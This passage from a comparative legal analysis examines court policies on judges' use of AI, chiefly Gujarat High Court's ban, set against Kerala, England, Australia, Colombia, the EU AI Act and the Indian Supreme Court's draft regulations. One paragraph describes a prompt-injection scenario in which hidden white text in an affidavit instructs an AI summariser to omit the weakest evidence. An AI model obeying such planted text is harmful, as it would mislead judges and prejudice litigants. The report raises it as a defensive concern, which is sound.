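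The Punjab and Haryana letter almost certainly covers a judgment that AI drafts and a judge then reviews, because drafting is "writing". It is less clear whether the letter also covers using AI to correct a judge's own grammar. Gujarat's ban does address this common use, though its clauses conflict.

The courts differ most on the use of AI to handle evidence. Australia's guide permits AI to summarise long documents, search large sets of files and create timelines. England's judiciary has tested AI for chronologies and document analysis, according to Rose. Clause 8.3 of Gujarat's policy bans the use of AI to organise evidence or summarise testimony. In a fraud trial with 2,000 bank transfers, an English judge might soon get a chronology from an approved tool, while a Gujarat judge would have to rely on the lawyers for one or make it by hand.

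Australia's permission is weak evidence that Gujarat's ban goes too far. The High Court of Australia is mainly a court of appeal and usually works from facts found by lower courts, whereas most of the judges under Gujarat's policy find the facts themselves. England is a better comparison because its guidance covers trial judges. That guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task but says judges must always read the underlying documents. Gujarat relies on the same safeguard for AI summaries of other documents (clause 10.3) but does not consider it enough for testimony.

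The English and Australian guides describe a danger that supports Gujarat's caution. A party can add "white text" to a document, such as white letters on a white background, which a computer can read but a person cannot see. For example, a party could hide an instruction in an affidavit for an AI tool to leave the weakest part of the account out of its summary. A judge may notice the omission when reading the affidavit, but may miss it if they use the summary to decide which pages to read.

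### Tools, records and penalties

| Court | Who approves tools | Record or disclosure of use | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | The High Court, except for public tools on general questions | A note in the record for research notes, briefs and bench memos | Misconduct |
| Kerala | The High Court or the Supreme Court | An audit of every use | Possible disciplinary action |
| Punjab and Haryana | No approval route | None mentioned | The court will view it "seriously" |
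| England and Wales | A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI | No general duty | None stated |
| High Court of Australia | The court, which has approved Microsoft 365 Copilot | None for ordinary uses | None stated |

Kerala is stricter than Gujarat about which tools judges can use. Its High Court tells judges and staff to avoid all cloud services, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, unless it or the Supreme Court has approved them. The stated reason is confidentiality, which doesn't explain why a judge shouldn't ask a free chatbot a general question about leases. But the rule is easier to apply than Gujarat's, because judges don't have to decide when a general question has become specific to a pending case.

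Kerala has also put at least one tool, Adalat.AI, into general use in its trial courts. Gujarat's policy is more permissive, but without a list of approved tools, it may give judges less AI they can use on a particular case than Kerala's does.

Kerala advises "extreme caution" even with approved tools, and imposes duties similar to Gujarat's. Judicial officers must check all legal citations, including those from case-law databases that use AI to generate or summarise results. A qualified translator or a judge must verify translations, and a person must supervise AI used for scheduling.

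Kerala's courts must also keep a detailed audit of every use of AI, showing which tool they used and how a person verified the output. Gujarat requires documentation for only a few kinds of preparatory paper. If a litigant questioned a translated document, a Kerala court should be able to show who checked it. The audit adds paperwork, which could be considerable in a court that transcribes 20 hearings a day unless the software creates the records itself.

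Anyone in Kerala who notices an error in an approved tool's output must report it to the principal district court. That court passes the report to the High Court's IT department for a safety review, which can protect others who use the same software.

Violating Kerala's AI policy can lead to disciplinary action, according to the Universidad de los Andes' catalogue entry, *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*. The policy applies only to the district judiciary, and Jhalnia discusses the resulting asymmetry between district and appellate courts. Gujarat's core ban probably covers High Court judges too.

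In England and Wales, judges may now use only approved tools for judicial work. These tools must keep data in the UK, provide enterprise data protection and have web access disabled. A steering group examines legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead. This review procedure is fuller than anything in Gujarat's policy.

The position statement is hard to reconcile with the English guidance it is meant to complement. The guidance advises judges to turn off the chat history in public chatbots and never to enter private information, which implies that they may use such chatbots for some purposes. But a public chatbot with web access would fail the position statement's conditions. Until the judiciary updates the guidance, an English judge would be safer following the newer position statement.

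The High Court of Australia enforces its choice of tools partly by blocking public chatbots on its desktop and laptop computers. Users can still open them on court iPads and smartphones, but must not enter confidential or other non-public information. Uses outside the permitted list need formal approval, which may involve the chief information officer, the chief executive or the Chief Justice. Gujarat's policy also covers judges' own phones, but that court cannot block websites on phones it does not control.

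None of these five sets of rules requires a judge to tell the parties about using AI. The English guidance is the most explicit, stating that judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. That treats AI like any other aid, such as a textbook or a conversation with a colleague. The comparison is reasonable for spelling corrections but weaker for an AI summary of the evidence, because the parties might want to point out what the summary omitted.

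The English and Australian guides state no penalty, whereas Gujarat treats every breach as misconduct. The threat of discipline probably makes judges more careful, but it can also discourage them from admitting mistakes. An English judge who accidentally pastes confidential facts into a chatbot should contact a senior judge and the Judicial Office, which can try to limit the damage, but a Gujarat judge who reported the same mistake would be admitting misconduct.

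### Colombia and the European Union

Colombia's Constitutional Court developed its rule from a case in which an autistic boy's family sought transport to his therapies, among other things, through a *tutela*, a fast-track claim to protect fundamental rights. In January 2023 the appeal judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about the right to health of children with autism and included the questions and answers in the reasons for the judgment. The Constitutional Court examined whether this had violated the right to due process, according to its press bulletin (Corte Constitucional, 2024).

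In ruling T-323 of 2024, the Colombian court found no violation because the judge had decided the case and given reasons before turning to ChatGPT. Justice Chitkara's Ludhiana bail order has a similar structure. Lexir (2024) summarises the Colombian decision as saying that AI does not replace a judge's autonomy and that its use needs controls that protect fundamental rights. The court expected judges to be open about using AI and told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines.

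The Constitutional Court could examine the ChatGPT answers because the judge had published them. Under Gujarat's policy, a judge who got similar answers from AI during general research would not have to mention them in the judgment, so the parties might never know to challenge them.

Peña Valenzuela argues in *From Code to Constitution* that this ruling and a later one from 2025 bring AI within the scope of fundamental rights. A Colombian litigant can therefore argue that a judge's use of AI violated the constitution. A litigant in Gujarat has no comparable precedent but could try a similar argument under Article 21 of India's Constitution.

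The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them. It classifies a system as high-risk if the system is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The category excludes purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, and some narrow or preparatory tasks. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers must manage risks, meet accuracy standards, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can supervise them.

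These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them for this group of systems, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". In Gujarat, clause 9.3's conditions for an approved tool cover only data handling. A program could meet all of them and still be bad at finding Indian precedents, a problem the EU's approach addresses before the software reaches a judge.

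### Do the rules work in practice?

There is little evidence so far on whether a busy judge can realistically review, verify and approve every AI output. The English pilots tested how reliable AI tools were, how much human checking they needed and how to handle sensitive material. The judiciary used the results to write its position statement, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News gives error rates or time savings, and it is hard to tell without them.

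Natalie Byrom's report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory is more critical of practice in the family courts. According to ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?*, Byrom argues that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology providers by default, without adequate regulation, oversight or safeguards. Gujarat could face the same problem once it starts approving commercial tools, because a data agreement does not give the court the expertise to evaluate them.

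Australia's guide recommends comparing AI with traditional methods on productivity, accuracy or time savings. If the High Court of Australia publishes such comparisons, other courts will have better evidence than general impressions.

Kerala's audit records may be the best source of evidence in India. Courts there should have been keeping them for more than a year. The records could show how often AI output needed correction, and in which tasks, though they would not include any use that judges kept secret. Punjab and Haryana's letter doesn't mention records, so that High Court will find it hard to tell whether its judges have stopped using AI for research or only stopped mentioning it.

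These differences between states may not last, because the Supreme Court's draft regulations would cover every High Court. But each High Court's chief justice would choose when they take effect there, according to the Allahabad High Court's copy of the draft, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026).

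## What would the Supreme Court's draft regulations change in Gujarat?

The Supreme Court's draft regulations would give Gujarat's courts a committee to approve AI tools, a register of those tools and a duty to tell the parties about AI use. They would not necessarily end the ban on AI drafting. As of early December 2026, they were apparently still a draft and so had no legal effect in the state.

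The Supreme Court's AI Committee, headed by Justice Narasimha, prepared the draft regulations, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. The court published them on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 20 June. On 16 June it extended the deadline to 15 July because stakeholders wanted more time, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026). The Gujarat High Court posted the extension notice on its website. Justice Narasimha also sat on the bench that decided the Essel case in July, while the consultation was open.

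The association of advocates-on-record, the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, was among those who responded. It urged caution in using AI in the judicial system, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

Reports from November differ slightly on the status of the rules. On 24 November, Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, still called them the Supreme Court's first draft rules. On 30 November, Bar and Bench reported that Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court had described the Supreme Court's 2026 regulations as a foundation for adopting AI across the judiciary. The report mentions no notification bringing them into force, and although the wording could suggest a final text, the draft also has "Regulations" and "2026" in its title.

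### What the draft would allow and forbid

Regulation 4 of the draft makes AI "strictly subservient" to human judgment and leaves questions of law and fact to judges alone. Gujarat's policy starts from the same principle, but the draft promotes the use of AI much more strongly. Regulation 16 requires every court to actively look for AI tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delays or make administration more efficient, and it creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", encourages courts to prefer active adoption to restraint when other things are equal.

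This presumption has drawn some of the strongest criticism. In *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations* (Alternative Law Forum), Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R argue that it puts the burden on people who want caution, when supporters of an AI system should first have to show that courts need it. In *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (a Jawaharlal Nehru University submission), Mishra, Narain and colleagues object on similar grounds and add that nobody has published an evaluation of the tools Indian courts already use, such as SUVAS and SUPACE.

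The objection is fair for tools that come close to judging. But the word "demonstrably" limits the duty in regulation 16, since a court need only look for tools with a proven benefit. Long delays also harm litigants, and a rule that demanded reasons only from AI's supporters would ignore that harm. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R also read the regulation as requiring individual officers to use AI, but the duty falls on courts, and regulation 40 lets the officer who supervises a system reject anything it produces.

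Regulation 19 lists permitted uses, including transcription, translation, legal research, document summaries and chatbots that explain court procedure to litigants. The list also includes checking new filings for defects, which Chief Justice Agarwal suggested in Sikkim but Gujarat's policy does not clearly allow.

The draft is stricter than the policy in one respect, because it would require prior written approval for each of these uses. Clause 9.2 of the policy currently lets a Gujarat judge ask a free chatbot a general legal question, but regulation 19 of the draft would require an approved tool even for that.

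Regulation 20 places absolute bans on risk scoring, on predicting how parties or witnesses will behave, and on using unexplainable AI systems where a person's rights or liberty may be materially affected. No authority may relax these bans. Gujarat's own rule also bans risk scoring, and the weak evidence for such scores supports the ban.

Regulation 20 of the Supreme Court's draft forbids a judge to reach an outcome through AI "alone or solely on the basis of" AI output. It treats any AI output on adjudication or sentencing as advice, which the judge must evaluate independently. Gujarat's clause 8.1 forbids both direct and indirect use of AI in decisions, so a judge may not ask for such advice at all.

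### One suggested order under both texts

Suppose a woman asks a court in Rajkot for interim maintenance, a monthly payment from her husband while their case continues. An approved AI tool reads the file, summarises the husband's testimony and suggests an order for 12,000 rupees a month, with reasons. The judge reads the papers, hears both lawyers and notices that the tool missed the husband's rental income. The judge orders 15,000 rupees and keeps about half of the tool's text.

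| Step | Gujarat's policy | Draft regulations |
|---|---|---|
| AI summarises the testimony | Banned (8.3) | Allowed with approval (19) |
| AI suggests the order | Banned (8.1) | Advice only (20); needs specific approval (19) |
| The judge evaluates it independently | Does not lift the ban | Required (20) |
| The judge signs the edited text | Banned (8.1 and probably 8.4) | No express ban; needs specific approval (19) |
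| The court tells the parties | Not required | Required (43) |

Under Gujarat's policy, the judge commits misconduct by asking for the suggestion, even though the judge then finds its mistake and changes the amount. The High Court could defend this result by arguing that the tool's figure of 12,000 may have anchored the judge, who might otherwise have settled on 18,000.

The draft could allow the same order, but only with specific written approval from the High Court's AI committee, which must record its reasons. Regulation 19 requires this approval for any use outside its illustrative list of permitted uses, and the list does not include suggesting or drafting judicial orders. A judge could not rely on approval of the tool for legal research, because regulation 11 limits each tool to its approved purpose.

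The judge must also evaluate the suggestion independently, a standard that the draft regulations do not define. The Rajkot judge clearly meets it. A judge who skimmed the suggested order for a minute and signed it probably would not, but the two case files might look much the same. Mishra and colleagues expect that people doing this kind of review will accept the machine's answer by default and mainly lend it legitimacy. Under Gujarat's complete ban, nobody has to assess how carefully a judge reviewed an AI suggestion, but careful work like the Rajkot judge's is also forbidden.

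The draft's ban on unexplainable systems could bring it closer to Gujarat's policy. The draft defines an explainable system as one that can give an understandable account of the reasoning and factors behind its output. An LLM can easily write such an account, but the account may not be accurate. If the draft requires accuracy, the ban may stop most LLMs from being used to suggest orders, but it would exclude very few if a plausible account is enough.

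The draft is inconsistent about this. Regulation 7 would subject opaque systems to closer scrutiny and restrict them in "high-risk" applications, which is milder than a ban. It also doesn't define "high-risk", which Shekhar and Shyam (2026), in *Commitments Without Architecture*, consider one of the draft's three main weaknesses.

Regulation 16 also bars AI from "dispute-outcome prediction". If the Rajkot tool had been trained on thousands of past maintenance orders, its figure would in effect be a prediction of what a court would award. It would be harder to call the figure a prediction if the tool applied the statute to the couple's finances.

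The ban on predicting outcomes is probably harder to relax than Mishra and colleagues suggest. They warn that a Chief Justice could relax it because it is not in regulation 20, but regulation 56 also forbids any relaxation that violates the general principles in Chapter II of the draft, which include regulation 16.

### Approval, records and disclosure

The draft regulations would add the most where Gujarat's policy sets no procedure. Regulation 33 would require each High Court to set up an AI committee, chaired by a judge with at least five years' standing and including at least two others. The committee would meet at least every three months and have a secretariat headed by an officer of district judge rank. Before approving a tool, it would need an assessment of the tool's training data, security and risks of bias and error, whereas Gujarat's policy requires only an agreement on data handling.

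Under regulation 37, a register would list approved tools and their purposes, suppliers, audits and recorded incidents. A judge could then check whether a translation program was approved for witness statements or only for published judgments. The court could publish the register, subject to confidentiality and security.

The courts would also have to audit each tool at least once a year, using only their own people. Shekhar and Shyam argue that these auditors could not inspect the systems they oversee. Mishra and colleagues point out that most AI systems run on outside servers, and they want independent auditors to have access under confidentiality agreements.

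Regulation 46 partly addresses this criticism by requiring contracts with suppliers to let the court's secretariat inspect a system and its underlying data. A small Indian company might accept that, but a large AI company may well refuse to let a state court inspect its main model.

Under regulation 39, the officer supervising a tool would have to immediately report any malfunction, error or bias that could have legal consequences. The secretariat would record incidents in a database and share what it learned with other High Courts. If a transcription program in Surat regularly confused two similar Gujarati words, for example, courts elsewhere could check their own transcripts for the same error.

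Clause 12 could discourage such reports in Gujarat, since an officer might have to admit relying on the output without checking it. The High Court could promise leniency for mistakes that people report promptly.

Litigants would notice regulation 43 most. It would require a court to tell the parties when AI materially helped with case management, document analysis or administration in a way that might affect their case. The wife in Rajkot could then ask what the tool had processed and point out what it missed. Under the draft, courts would also have to declare any use of AI they initiate, and anyone who files a document prepared with AI would have to declare that. Gujarat's policy places no duties on lawyers or litigants.

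The published draft omits the forms for these declarations, as Mishra and colleagues note, so it is hard to tell how much detail they would require. If lawyers had to declare every AI spelling correction, almost every petition might soon carry a certificate, and judges would stop reading the certificates.

The draft also covers tribunals, such as the company law tribunal in the Essel case. It probably does not cover the state tax officer in the Faiz case, because its definition of a court includes tribunals and statutory commissions but not government departments.

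The draft would weaken Gujarat's requirement that every AI output be verified. Regulation 8 lets a responsible officer skip verification for reasons recorded in writing. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want the regulations to spell out limited grounds for skipping it. It is hard to think of a good ground for leaving citations unchecked. A judge hearing an urgent application could record that there was no time to check a precedent, but a fake precedent would still undermine the order under the Supreme Court's Essel ruling.

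Regulation 52 would give a litigant harmed by a prohibited use of AI the right to apply to the court concerned, which could make any appropriate order. Shekhar and Shyam criticise the regulation for covering only prohibited uses. A litigant who lost because of a bad AI translation would have no claim under it, since translation is a permitted use. Other legal remedies would remain, and a High Court could create its own complaints procedure.

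The limit matters particularly in Gujarat because the policy there bans more than the draft does. If a judge signed an AI-written judgment after reviewing it properly, the losing party could not use regulation 52, because regulation 20 does not ban such judgments. The judge could still face discipline under clause 12 of the Gujarat policy. The draft provides for suspending an AI system after a violation, but not for punishing the person who misused it.

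### Which text would prevail?

Under clause 13 of the policy, as reproduced on TaxGuru, the policy is subject to any "direction or circular" on AI from the Supreme Court or its eCommittee. The draft regulations, published for comment, are not yet either of these, so the policy applies unchanged for now.

Even once finalised, the regulations would not take effect in Gujarat automatically. Under regulation 1(2)(b), each High Court's Chief Justice decides when they start in that court and in the courts and tribunals below it. The Chief Justice has no deadline and may choose different dates for different provisions. Gujarat could start the register and the incident database immediately and delay the presumption in favour of AI, even indefinitely. Mishra and colleagues warn that such selective enforcement would undermine the whole framework. LiveLaw reported that Agarwal defended the Gujarat policy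 in May, but whoever was Chief Justice at the time would make the decision.

Once in force in Gujarat, the regulations would probably override the High Court's policy under clause 13 wherever the two conflicted. It would be odd if the policy yielded to a circular from the eCommittee but not to formal rules from the Supreme Court, even though regulations are arguably neither a direction nor a circular.

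However, a judge could comply with both texts despite many of their differences. For example, the draft permits AI advice on a judgment but does not require it, so a judge who never asks for advice obeys both. A judge who used an AI summary of a published judgment without disclosing it might satisfy the policy but break the draft's disclosure rule, and would have to follow the draft as well.

Similarly, Regulation 54(4) gives the regulations priority over administrative instructions where the regulations protect a person more. This would favour the draft's rules on telling parties about AI, but Gujarat's policy on checking citations. The ban on using AI to draft judgments is harder to classify. The High Court would argue that it protects litigants from careless decisions, but someone who has waited years for a judgment may not feel protected by a rule that makes the wait longer.

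### Can the Supreme Court bind the High Courts?

The draft does not identify the legal power behind it. Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own practice and procedure, with the President's approval. That power covers only the Supreme Court, so it does not clearly settle whether the draft would apply to High Courts, the question raised in Dave's *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts?* (2026).

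Regulation 24 would have a body inside the Supreme Court set "minimum mandatory standards" for every court. Mishra and colleagues see no evident basis for this, and point out that the High Courts have their own powers over procedure and the lower courts under Articles 225, 227 and 235.

Some of this criticism would be weaker if a High Court adopted the regulations voluntarily. The draft requires a notification from each Chief Justice, which suggests that the drafters saw the problem, even though they also wrote of mandatory national standards. But the Constitution gives control of the lower courts to the High Court as a whole, so a decision by its judges as a body would be safer than a notification from the Chief Justice alone.

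The Supreme Court could avoid much of the dispute by laying down rules in a judgment, because the law it declares binds all courts in India under Article 141. The Essel ruling on fake citations already has that force. But a judgment would be a clumsy way to set up committees and registers, and it would give High Courts less chance to comment.

Mishra and colleagues suggest formal rules for the Supreme Court alone, with a model text that each High Court could adopt under its own powers. The eCommittee has already issued model rules for live-streaming court hearings. Using a model text for AI would be legally safer, but it would allow 25 different versions, and a litigant's right to know about AI would depend on the state.

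Whether the Supreme Court has the power to impose the regulations is a less pressing question in Gujarat than elsewhere, because the High Court already accepts the Supreme Court's directions in clause 13. But the High Court wrote that clause and can revise it.

### Could Gujarat keep its stricter rules?

Regulation 33(3)(c) would let a High Court's AI committee issue extra directions to suit local needs, as long as they are consistent with the national minimum standards. The word "minimum" suggests that a court may be stricter. The national body that would write these standards does not exist yet, so it is not yet known whether Gujarat's policy would comply with them.

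The committee could also preserve much of the policy without issuing any directions. Regulation 18 lets it choose the areas of work in which courts may use AI, and regulation 19 requires its approval for each use. If it never approved a tool for drafting judgments, Gujarat's judges could not lawfully use one.

Regulation 16(2) limits this freedom. Anyone who restricts AI must give written reasons, and the restriction must be reasonable and go no further than the concern requires. Gujarat's bans would fare differently under this test:

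- The ban on risk scores in bail cases is safe, because regulation 20 contains the same ban.
- The ban on AI-written judgments has a reasonable chance. The High Court has given written reasons for keeping judicial reasoning human, and the research on anchoring supports some restriction, though perhaps only on drafts that a judge sees before deciding.
- The ban on organising evidence is harder to defend in full, because it covers even purely clerical sorting.
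- The ban on correcting office notes would probably fail, because the High Court gives no reason for it.

A Chief Justice could not easily exempt Gujarat from this test after bringing it into force, and it would be simpler to delay the start of regulation 16. Regulation 56 allows exceptions for particular courts or circumstances, but not if they violate the general principles, which include regulation 16.

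The High Court could also turn its policy into formal rules of court. Regulation 54 preserves the duties that such rules impose on judges if the rules were made under the Constitution or a statute. Rules for the lower courts would require the Governor's approval.

Even without these steps, a ban that failed the test might survive for some time. The draft doesn't specify who could strike down an unreasonable restriction. The proposed national body could recommend action on grievances about the use of AI, but it is unclear whether a judge who was refused permission to use AI would have such a grievance. The judge could ask the High Court to reconsider or challenge it in court, but few trial judges would want to challenge the institution that controls their postings and promotions over a drafting tool.
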